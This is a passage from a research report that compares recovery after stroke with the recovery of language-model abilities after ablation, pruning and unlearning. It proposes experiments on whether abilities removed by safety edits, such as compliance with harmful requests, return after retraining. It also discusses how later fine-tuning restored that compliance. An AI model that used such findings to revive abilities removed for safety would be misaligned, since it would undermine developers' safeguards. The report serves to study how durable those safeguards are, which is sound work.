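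A link between therapy and recovery could run in either direction, because a patient who is already recovering may manage more therapy. Trials that assign therapy at random can show whether it aids recovery, but they often leave out people too ill or confused to take part. Dromerick and colleagues screened 2,077 patients to enrol 72.

The effect of stroke type on recovery is difficult to separate from the effect of initial severity. *Comparing upper limb motor recovery in subacute ischaemic stroke and intracerebral haemorrhage* combined data from three studies, covering 200 patients whose strokes came from a blocked vessel and 58 whose strokes came from bleeding. The patients with bleeding regained more arm movement, but they had started 4 to 10 points lower on the Fugl-Meyer scale and were still up to 4 points behind after six months. Their larger gain may reflect a difference in how the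 brain recovers from bleeding, or only their lower starting scores.

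## How brain damage and network ablation differ

After a stroke, a patient's brain keeps changing for months, even without treatment, whereas a language model with fixed weights does not change after ablation. This and several other differences limit which findings about brains we can apply to networks.

### Time, training and biology

*A unified neurocomputational bilateral model of spoken language production in healthy participants* (Chang and Lambon Ralph, 2020) describes a study of people with very mild aphasia who recovered well. A few days after the stroke, activity in the left hemisphere during listening had dropped sharply. After two weeks, activity had risen in both hemispheres and was highest in the right. Months later, the peak had moved back to the left. A frozen model doesn't change over time like this. Its self-repair happens within a single forward pass, and it will respond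 the same way a year later. Patients' early improvement is therefore no reason to expect an edited model to regain an ability without training.

A lasting deficit also means something different in a frozen model. If an animal still can't do a task weeks after losing a brain area, it probably needed that area, because connected regions have had time to adjust. The zebra finches that lost Nif, for example, were singing normally within two days. In a frozen model, later components never adjust to a missing input, so the disruption lasts until someone retrains the model. An ablation test is therefore like testing those birds in the first few hours, and a failure does not show that the removed component held the ability.

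A damaged network relearns only if someone resumes training it. *The roles of the “ventral” semantic and “dorsal” pathways in conduite d'approche* damaged a small network that imitates speech, partly by cutting 20% of the links into one layer, then resumed training to begin the "recovery" phase. The training data and the optimiser (the algorithm that updates the weights) therefore stand in for both biology and therapy. Much of patients' early recovery probably happens without extra practice, as in Byblow and colleagues' trial. A network has no equivalent of this, so we cannot convert weeks of a patient's recovery into a number of updates.

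Networks also have no swelling, blood supply or growth signals, and no counterpart to the general health that some forecasts for patients depend on. For example, Busby, Riccardi and colleagues (2026), in *Digital Twin Model of Treatment Outcomes in Post-Stroke Aphasia*, built a model to predict how well individual patients name things during language treatment and to estimate the effect of health factors that patients could change.

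The biological differences matter most for the timing of retraining. Training soon after an injury may help an animal because its neurons are forming new connections unusually fast. A model's weights don't change while it is stored, so we can't infer from animals that retraining a model the day after an edit will restore more than the same retraining a year later.

### Where the damage falls

After small strokes in mice, the response to the affected paw returned in or near its original area, so it makes sense to look for recovery in the surrounding tissue. Neurons in an MLP layer have no equivalent surroundings, because their numbering doesn't indicate how close they are to each other. Shuffling their order and rearranging their weights to match would leave the model computing exactly the same function.

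Layers have an order, and within one forward pass only later layers can respond to a removal. But a backup need not be near the part it replaces, and a threshold such as the 0.8 to 1 mm² in mice can't be converted into a number of artificial neurons. Co-activation is a more useful measure of closeness, since it identified most of GPT-2's backup name movers before any ablation.

A stroke also follows the blood vessels, so it tends to damage certain combinations of regions, whatever those regions do. A developer instead chooses components that seem to matter for one ability. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice matters in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*. They fine-tuned OLMoE and a similar model without experts, OLMo, on transcripts from people with Broca's aphasia, whose speech is effortful and has little grammar,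 or Wernicke's aphasia, whose speech is fluent but often makes little sense. They then targeted the parts of each model that contributed most to learning each kind of transcript.

The researchers then overwrote up to 2% of the parts with random weights (about 20 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts) and gave the models a text version of a standard aphasia test. Damaging the targets lowered scores more than damaging the same number of random parts. When asked how it was today, OLMoE replied only "Yes" after damage to the Broca targets, but gave a sensible sentence after random damage. So although lesion size helps to forecast recovery from strokes, it is a poor guide to the effect of a targeted edit.

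It is less clear that the targets were specific to a type of aphasia. In OLMo, damaging either set of targets had similar effects on grammar tests and led to similarly low scores. The method may have partly picked parts that matter for language in general. OLMoE's two sets were easier to tell apart, and its score fell faster after damage to the Wernicke targets.

This overlap is common in networks, where one neuron may serve many concepts, so removing neurons rarely affects only one ability. Losing an ability does not show that the removed neurons were devoted to it, and retraining on a different ability that used the same neurons might restore some of the lost one. Brains have overlap too, since some neurons respond to more than one whisker, so brains and networks differ in how much overlap they have.

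Finally, researchers can copy a network, which gives them exact controls that patient cohorts lack. *Self-organizing map models of language acquisition* describes simulations of 17 bilingual patients, each of whom had therapy in only one language. The researchers could train each simulated patient in both languages, starting from the same damage each time.

Patients differ in age, health and experience before their strokes, whereas copies of one model differ only in which part was removed. A factor that explains why some patients recover better than others may therefore not explain differences in recovery among the copies.

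### Comparing the errors of models and patients

Several studies from 2026 directly compared damaged models with people who have aphasia. Three of them damaged LLaVA 1.6, a 13-billion-parameter model that can name pictures, by adding random noise to the weights of one layer at a time.

In *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to damage a multimodal language model so that it reproduced the mix of errors each of 278 patients with aphasia made when naming 175 pictures. They sorted responses into seven categories, including correct answers, related words ("dog" for "cat"), similar-sounding words ("mat" for "cat") and invented words. For 97.8% of patients, some damaged version of the model matched the patient's results in at least six categories to within the normal variation between two sittings of the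 test.

That figure comes from picking the best of 200,000 versions for each patient. In a fairer comparison, the researchers drew only five types of damage at random and found a match on at least six categories for 35% of patients. Artificial profiles with the same spread of scores in each category, but no relation between categories, matched 26%. The damaged model therefore captured some of the pattern in which patients' errors occur together, but much less than the first figure suggests.

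The main exception was errors that replaced a word with a similar-sounding one. These made up about 38% of responses in patients who mostly made this kind of error, but averaged no more than about 8% in LLaVA, even with damage to the most susceptible layer. This is probably because LLaVA builds words from pieces of text and does not store them by sound.

A damaged model can make the same mix of errors as patients but make them on different pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) compared 165,375 scored responses from 88 patients with about 37 million naming attempts by damaged versions of LLaVA. For each category of response, they tested whether the pictures that produced it most often in patients also did so in the model.

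| Category of response | Rank correlation across pictures |
|---|---|
| Correct | 0.50 |
| Unrelated word | 0.44 |
| No response | 0.42 |
| Word related in both meaning and sound | 0.41 |
| Invented word resembling the right one | 0.35 |
| Word related in meaning | 0.32 |
| Similar-sounding word | 0.11 |
| Other invented word | 0.08 |

The last two correlations were not statistically significant. The researchers had predicted this because LLaVA has no stage that assembles the sounds of a word, and their advance prediction makes the result more convincing than a pattern noticed afterwards. The agreement is still only moderate. Excluding failures to respond, the most common type of error always differed between patients and the model.

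The results hardly varied across 50 sets of random noise, but this shows only that one model breaks in a consistent way. In four smaller models, the correlation for correct answers was between 0.21 and 0.27. The researchers used different software for these models, so size may not explain the difference.

*Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability* relates the model's errors to places in the brain. The researchers used data from 214 patients for picture naming and 184 for sentence completion to predict where a person's brain damage lies from the mix of errors alone. They then predicted lesions from the errors of damaged versions of LLaVA and compared each one with the average real lesion of the five patients whose errors were most similar. The predicted lesion matched this average more closely than it matched the lesions of randomly chosen patients in 67% of 1,987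 naming conditions and 68% of 2,228 sentence-completion conditions, but the correlation improved on average by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentence completion.

This is weak evidence that the model is organised like a brain. The prediction uses only the proportion of each type of error, so a random generator that produced the same proportions would have scored just as well. The researchers accept that the patients' data may explain the model's apparent split between meaning errors and sound errors, which pointed to different brain pathways. Two of the researchers also own stakes in companies with patents on the method.

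Roll and colleagues made the broadest comparison and found the largest differences. They damaged their five models in 2,528 ways, each time setting between a quarter and all of the weights in one matrix to zero. This produced 112,426 responses to prompts for tasks such as describing a scene or repeating a sentence. Another language model then checked each response for 21 symptoms. The human responses included 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without it. The table shows how often some symptoms appeared. Both columns include some responses from healthy people or undamaged models.

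| Symptom | Human responses | Model responses |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear meaning | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Difficulty finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Wandering off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |
| Repeating in a loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |

Symptoms also combined differently. In a smaller set checked by human experts, 50 of 306 human texts matched a classic type of aphasia, compared with none of 255 model texts. Some of the repetition may occur because the researchers always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. Even without the repetition and off-topic symptoms, large differences would remain in the other symptoms.

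Roll and colleagues found that some damaged models resembled certain types of aphasia more than others, which partly agrees with Wang, Zheng and colleagues. Researchers who look for the best match can therefore report a resemblance even if most damaged models fail in ways that patients rarely do.

### Similar symptoms do not show similar recovery

None of these studies retrained the damaged models and compared their recovery with that of patients. Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues came closest, with a further test on 68 patients who had taken the naming test at least four times. If recovery resembles a reduction in damage, patients who improve faster should match versions of the model with less and less noise. The correlation was in the expected direction but weak (−0.22) and not statistically significant. The patients' scores changed little during the study, so the test could easily have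 missed a real relationship.

Even a strong correlation would have been weak evidence about relearning. Reducing the noise brings a model back towards its original weights, whereas a model that relearns an ability after a deletion has to do so without the missing part. Wang, Sun and colleagues did retrain their damaged models, but they judged recovery by benchmark scores and sample responses rather than by comparing it with patients' progress.

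More generally, recovery shouldn't be inferred from symptoms because two systems can behave alike but differ in spare capacity. Chang and Lambon Ralph trained small networks to repeat words through two pathways, which stood for the left and right hemispheres. They divided the 90 units in each intermediate layer between the pathways in five ways, ranging from 15 on the left and 75 on the right to 75 on the left and 15 on the right. All five versions repeated words about equally well, but losing the left pathway would leave the first version with 75 units per intermediate layer to relearn the task and the last with 15.

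### What brains and networks share

The last example also supports keeping the analogy. Brains and networks both learn from experience, spread an ability over many parts and use the same parts for several abilities. An explanation of recovery that depends only on these features may hold for both. Chang and Lambon Ralph draw two such explanations from earlier simulations. Relearning adjusts the surviving units when a task has one pathway, and can also shift work between pathways when it has several. In both cases, the remaining capacity limits recovery.

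Damage to the left hemisphere more often leaves lasting aphasia than damage to the right, possibly because the left has more of the capacity for language to begin with. Similarly, a language model with two routes to an answer might recover less well after losing the route with more capacity. Makin and Krakauer propose that surviving brain tissue mainly strengthens what it already does weakly. Neither idea depends on blood or growth signals, so both could hold in networks.

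There is some evidence that networks can imitate an individual patient's recovery. The simulations of 17 bilingual patients closely matched the patients' real progress. However, researchers had built those networks to represent human language and fitted them to each patient's history, so a language model trained only to predict text may not recover like a person.

Brains and neural networks can both have unused capacity, but for different reasons. Chang and Lambon Ralph suggest that a healthy brain reduces activity in part of its language network to save energy and can permanently increase it after damage. Ordinary transformer training doesn't penalize activity, so it creates no similar pressure to keep capacity in reserve. Mixture-of-experts models leave most experts idle on each token, but their developers fix the number in use, so the router cannot activate more experts after a deletion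 than before.

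## Predictions from lesion research and how to test them

Lesion research suggests five predictions about safety edits. The predictions are this report's inferences, since lesion researchers were not writing about language models, though sources occasionally propose something close. Studies from 2025 and 2026 bear on all five, but most pruned models to make them smaller rather than to remove a particular ability.

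Each test needs a control model that never had the ability. The researcher deletes the same components from the control and then trains it the same way, because the deletion may slow a model's learning in general.

Some of the tests also need text that is unrelated to the ability. Topic is an unreliable guide, so it is better to compare how well the original model and the control predict the text before any edit. If the original model predicts it better, the ability helps with that text, and training on the text rewards the ability. If both models predict it equally well, the text counts as unrelated.

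### Size

After small strokes in mice, the response to the affected paw returned in or near its original area, but larger strokes shifted it towards the opposite hemisphere. The corresponding prediction for neural networks is that closely related components will make up for a small removal, but the network will recover from a large one slowly or not at all. Robertson and Murre proposed something similar for damaged brain circuits.

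Pruning experiments give this prediction some support. *No Free Swap* (2026) removed layers from the 36-layer model Qwen3-8B and retrained it for 200 updates. The same training also lowered the intact model's perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 23.5 to 17.3. After allowing for this, retraining undid 60% of the damage from removing one layer and 48% from removing three.

Networks recover much less after much larger removals. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) removed the layers that mattered least for accuracy and then retrained the models. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, models that had lost a quarter, half and three quarters of their layers scored about 60, 42 and 12. The choice of layers hardly mattered when a quarter were removed, but when half were removed, models that had lost random layers scored only about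 20.

The number of deleted weights is a poor measure of a targeted edit's size. After Lo and colleagues deleted half of DistilBERT's neurons, the model regained most of its ability within two epochs. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) sharply reduced a model's compliance with harmful requests by zeroing at most about 0.001% of its weights, and later fine-tuning largely restored that compliance.

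A test should therefore define the size of an edit by how much of the ability's support it removes. A researcher could make four edits that delete components supplying 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% of the direct effect on correct answers, then retrain each model on the same text that rewards the ability. The main measure is the number of retraining steps to recovery, compared with a control that has the same deletions.

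The prediction is also that components closely related to the deleted ones will take over. A component could count as closely related if its activity rose and fell with that of the deleted ones in the intact model. To test which components took over, the researcher can return groups of surviving components to their weights from before retraining and measure how far the score falls.

The prediction would be weakened if the edited models all recovered equally fast relative to their controls, or if distantly related components produced most of the recovery after the smallest deletion. Comparing how many points each model regains would repeat the mistake behind the 70% rule.

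### Existing capacity

When mice lost the patch of cortex for one whisker, surrounding neurons that already responded to that whisker responded more strongly, and no additional neurons began responding to it. If neural networks behave similarly, recovery depends on surviving components that already perform part of the task, and finding these backups before retraining should help predict how fast the ability returns.

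Other researchers have already proposed parts of this idea. Lo and colleagues suggested that neurons that relearn a concept may have been primed by responding to similar concepts. Song and colleagues proposed that knowledge closer to a model's output returns faster, and J-Access supported this, but only in models with no components deleted.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) provides further indirect evidence. A new network, trained from random weights to imitate an unlearned model, behaved like that model but relearned the removed ability much more slowly, presumably because it never had machinery that the unlearned model retained.

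Backups in frozen models are a less certain guide to recovery. *Conditional Co-Ablation* did not retrain any model, and Ahmad and colleagues found that some components that seem to compensate only oppose the answer less. Forecasters should therefore count components that actively support the answer separately from those that only oppose it less.

A researcher could test the forecast by making several dozen edited copies of one model that all score about the same, as Plaut did with lesions at different sites, but differ in how much backup they have left. Before any retraining, the researcher would add up how much more important each surviving component has become, then retrain every copy on the same text and count the steps to recovery. A control with the same deletions would show how much of any delay comes from a general difficulty in learning.

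The total should predict recovery for edits that the researcher did not use to fit the relationship. It should also predict recovery better than simpler measures, such as the score straight after the edit or the share of weights deleted. If it adds nothing to these, it fails as a forecasting method.

Even a successful forecast would not show that the backups cause recovery, because edits that leave more backups may differ in other ways. To check, the researcher could freeze the backups' weights during one retraining run and the weights of equally many other components during a second. If freezing the backups slowed recovery no more than freezing the others, existing capacity would be the wrong explanation. But a frozen backup still contributes what it did before, so a third run should delete the backups.

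### Diaschisis

When zebra finches lost the brain area Nif, their songs degraded, then returned to normal within days as connected neurons adjusted. If a neural network responds similarly, part of the immediate loss would come from disruption to later parts of the network that relied on the removed part, which brief training on unrelated data can repair. A test right after the removal would then overstate how much of the ability is gone.

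*Ghosted Layers* (2026) describes a plausible mechanism. When a block of layers is removed, the next layer receives the residual stream from before the block, although it learned to process the stream from after the block. The paper's method reduces this mismatch without retraining by inserting a fixed linear correction where the block was.

Such corrections do not always work. *SHIFT-LLM* (2026) describes a similar one that lowered average accuracy from 38.2% to 36.1% when the removed layers were chosen at random. The paper's explanation is that those layers performed computations too complex for a simple correction to approximate.

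Pruned models can also retain answers that they fail to give. Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, zeroed half the weights of Qwen3-8B and asked it questions in several languages. The share of correct answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8% when the model always chose its most probable next token. But the share of questions with at least one correct answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. In Swahili, adding one worked example to the prompt cut the gap between the intact and pruned models from 23.5 percentage points to 5.5. These results show that a simple output test can overstate a loss, but they don't show that later training would reverse it.

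Retraining gives mixed results. In *The Fragility and Dynamics of LLM Pruning-Recovery Steps*, Salim, Rinartha and colleagues (2026) pruned language models and tested them on school mathematics. At 50% pruning, 27% of the replies were incoherent, often because the model got stuck in a loop, so part of the accuracy was lost because the model failed to answer at all. Yet brief training on general instructions raised the average score across all tests by only about 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

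That average combines abilities whose scores moved in different directions. When Salim and colleagues had used mathematics problems to decide which parts to keep, general instruction training after 50% pruning raised the instruction-following score from 0.31 to 0.40, while the mathematics score fell from 0.20 to 0.18. This training rewards following instructions, so the gain is not evidence of diaschisis. The mathematics result gives no sign that unrelated training restored that ability.

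Sondej and Yang (2025), in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, found a pattern that fits the prediction better. In each of 50 unlearning runs, they recorded the model's accuracy on hazardous questions when its error on text that unlearning was not meant to affect had risen by 0.1%, then continued unlearning. Later retraining never raised accuracy above the recorded level. Retraining therefore recovered only accuracy that had been lost alongside general damage to the model, and the earlier loss lasted.

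Sondej and Yang attribute this to features shared between facts. By their estimate, unlearning that Paris is the capital of France also weakens the model's knowledge that Madrid is the capital of Spain, 84% as much. Retraining on other facts can repair the features they share with the removed ones. However, Sondej and Yang retrained on facts from the same category as the removed ones, so their result does not show that retraining on unrelated text would be enough to recover them.

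A direct test would train the edited model only on unrelated text and measure the ability after 10, 100 and 1,000 updates. A control with the same deletions and training should score near chance throughout. An intact copy of the original model should also receive this training, to show whether the text improves or harms the ability in an undamaged model. In a separate run, the researcher leaves the weights unchanged and inserts a linear correction fitted on the same text. If the correction and the brief training restore similar amounts of the ability on the same questions, downstream breakage probably caused that part of the loss.

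The prediction fails if the edited model gains no more than its control. A slow gain over thousands of updates would not support it either, because training should repair breakage quickly if the surviving parts still hold what they need.

### Timing

Slow-growing brain tumours often spare abilities that a stroke in the same place would destroy. *Modeling spatio-temporal dynamics of network damage and network recovery* cites experiments on rats, cats and monkeys in which the interval between lesions strongly affected the resulting deficits.

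This suggests that removing a network's components in stages, with training in between, allows more compensation than removing them all at once. A developer who edits a model gradually to protect its other abilities might also help the unwanted ability survive.

Randrianantenaina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely*. They pruned LLaMA-2-7B either in one cut or in 32 stages, with the same total training. The table shows perplexity on Wikipedia text, where lower is better and the intact model scores 5.5.

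| Weights removed | One cut | Stages |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6.5 | 6.7 |
| 70% | 11.5 | 11.0 |
| 90% | 34.2 | 21.0 |

Removing weights in stages made little difference until most of them were gone. At the highest level of removal, four stages were nearly as good as 32, with a perplexity of 22.0. The training between cuts was essential, because removing 90% of the weights in stages without it gave a perplexity of 463. Each result comes from a single run.

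The gradual method also reselected which weights to remove at each stage, after the model had adapted. It may have done better because it removed different weights, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of timing.

Other pruning studies only partly agree. According to *One Shot vs. Iterative* (2025), pruning all at once tends to work better when less than about 80% of the weights are removed, while pruning in stages works better above that level and in transformers. *IteRABRe* (2025) found that removing blocks in rounds, with training after each, generally preserved language and reasoning better than direct removal. The training helped much less with knowledge, which many safety edits target.

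*Simulation of neuroplasticity in a CNN-based in-silico model of neurodegeneration* damaged an image-recognition network in stages and retrained it as the damage progressed, which produced a more lifelike decline than earlier simulations. Those simulations had no retraining, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the difference came from the staged damage and how much from the retraining.

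One possible reason for an advantage is that training strengthens backups. In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025), self-repair after the loss of one attention head increased as the model trained further on indirect object identification. The researchers call this an initial finding and have not established the cause.

To isolate timing, a researcher would fix the list of components in advance and delete exactly the same ones under three schedules:

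| Schedule | Deletion | Training on text that rewards the ability |
|---|---|---|
| Stages | A quarter of the list, four times | 250 updates after each deletion |
| One early deletion | The whole list | 1,000 updates afterwards |
| One late deletion | The whole list | 750 updates before and 250 afterwards |

The test compares final excess recovery across the schedules, each with its own never-taught control. Staged deletion should produce more excess recovery than the early deletion, even though it leaves less training after the last cut. Producing more than only the late deletion would be weak support, because the late deletion gives the model less time to adapt to any damage. If staged deletion does no better than the early deletion, the prediction is wrong for that ability and amount of damage.

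Repeating the test with text unrelated to the ability would make it more useful to developers. If cutting in stages helps the ability survive only when the training between cuts rewards that ability, a developer could edit gradually without much added risk by leaving text that rewards it out of that training.

### Use

Monkeys that received no training after a small stroke lost more of their finger map than the stroke itself had destroyed. Making them use the affected hand prevented this further loss. The simplest corresponding prediction for networks is that an ability returns only if later training rewards it.

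Yoon and colleagues have already contradicted that version. They restored forgotten names of authors using questions about other authors, and forgotten Harry Potter trivia using meaningless text.

Experiments in very small networks suggest when a removed ability returns. In *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer networks to recognise inputs that satisfy any of several logical rules. They erased one rule in three ways, then retrained the networks for up to 60 epochs. The table shows how often a network came to recognise at least 80% of the inputs that fit the erased rule.

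| How they erased the rule | Retrained on that rule only | Retrained on all the rules | Retrained on the other rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training in reverse on the rule | 100% | 100% | 46% |
| Subtracting the weight change that the rule produces | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Training a second network to imitate the first without the rule | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The first two methods had barely changed the weights. When Kodama and colleagues retrained the resulting networks, even on unrelated rules, the weights moved almost directly back along the path they had taken during erasure. The researchers conclude that training on the other rules restores features that all the rules share, and that random drift does not explain the recovery. The second network had quite different weights, so there was no small change to reverse.

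The bottom row of the table also shows that reward is not always enough to restore an ability. The second network was trained on all the rules, including the erased one, but did not recover that rule within 60 epochs.

These results fit a narrower prediction that unrelated training can reverse a light edit but cannot restore a function that only the deleted components performed. The prediction is still an inference because Kodama and colleagues did not delete any components.

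The test compares a light edit with a deletion that leaves the model with the same initial score. The researcher retrains copies of both models on three kinds of text: unrelated text, text in the same form as the test questions but with different content, and text that the ability helps the model predict. Every copy gets the same number of updates and has its own control. The researcher holds deleted weights at zero so that retraining can't rebuild the missing component in its old place, and records the score throughout retraining.

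After a deletion, training on unrelated text may still bring an early gain by repairing downstream damage. The narrower prediction fails if excess recovery then keeps rising as training on that text continues, well past the level that a linear correction or brief training can reach.

### A two-by-two experiment

One experiment can test the predictions about existing capacity, diaschisis and use. The researcher deletes either the primary components alone or the primary components and their backups, then retrains the network on text related or unrelated to the lost ability.

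An invented language would make a suitable ability, because no existing text contains it. The experiment has four steps:

1. Train a language model further on ordinary text mixed with translations from the invented language. Train a control from the same starting point, without the language.
2. Find the primary components by their direct effect on correct translations. Delete them temporarily and look for components whose importance grows, which are the likely backups.
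3. Delete the primaries from one copy of the model, and the primaries and backups from another. Delete the same components from copies of the control.
4. Retrain each edited model and its control on either ordinary text or new sentences in the invented language. Test them all on sentences that appear nowhere in the training.

In the hypothetical results below, the original model translates 90% of the test sentences correctly. The controls score 10% after the deletions and still score 10% after retraining on ordinary text.

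| Deleted (hypothetical results) | Retraining text | After deletion | After 100 updates | After 5,000 updates | Control after 5,000 | Excess recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primaries | Ordinary | 50% | 66% | 66% | 10% | 0.70 |
| Primaries | Invented language | 50% | 74% | 84% | 30% | 0.90 |
| Primaries and backups | Ordinary | 18% | 26% | 26% | 10% | 0.20 |
| Primaries and backups | Invented language | 18% | 28% | 42% | 26% | 0.25 |

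Excess recovery in the second row, for example, is (84 − 30) ÷ (90 − 30) = 0.90. Before retraining, the same calculation gives 0.50 for the models without primaries and 0.10 for those that also lack backups, because some of the ability survived the deletion. Retraining's contribution is the change from these starting values.

In the last row, the edited model's score rises by 24 points and its control's by 16, so excess recovery grows only from 0.10 to 0.25. Training on ordinary text alone brings it to 0.20. The researcher would need several training runs to tell whether the difference of 0.05 means that practice in the language restored anything more.

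These patterns would support or count against the three predictions:

| Prediction | Supporting pattern in the hypothetical results | Pattern that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Diaschisis | Ordinary text raises the score from 50% to 66% within 100 updates, then no further | The score stays at 50% on ordinary text |
| Use, narrower version | With the primaries gone, the invented language brings excess recovery to 0.90 and ordinary text only to 0.70 | Ordinary text keeps raising the score until it matches the invented language |
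| Existing capacity | Training on the language adds 0.40 when the backups remain and 0.15 when they are gone | Training on the language adds as much without the backups |

The existing capacity result could also be explained by the second edit deleting more of the network. An extra run could test this by deleting the primaries and the same number of non-backup components as there were backups, chosen to do similar damage to the model's general abilities. If excess recovery after training on the language still reaches about 0.85, losing the backups matters more than the amount deleted. If it reaches only 0.30, the amount deleted is the better explanation. A result in between would suggest that both contribute.

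The two edits also start from different scores, so this experiment cannot show that backups predict recovery among edits that look equally successful. Testing this requires the larger set of edits with matched scores.

Testing the prediction about timing requires one more run, which deletes the primaries and backups in four stages, with the 5,000 updates on the invented language spread between the stages. Deleting everything at once gave an excess recovery of 0.25, so a result of 0.45 would favour the prediction, and 0.25 or less would count against it.

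A serious drawback of the invented language is that the model would have learned it recently, and Deeb and Roger found that some unlearning methods remove recently taught facts more thoroughly than knowledge from pretraining. A second version could use a subject that developers had filtered out of the control's pretraining data. But the two models would then have developed separately, and head 7 in layer 12 might have a very different function in each. The researcher would therefore have to match the deletions by size, depth and damage to general abilities, rather than delete the same components from both.
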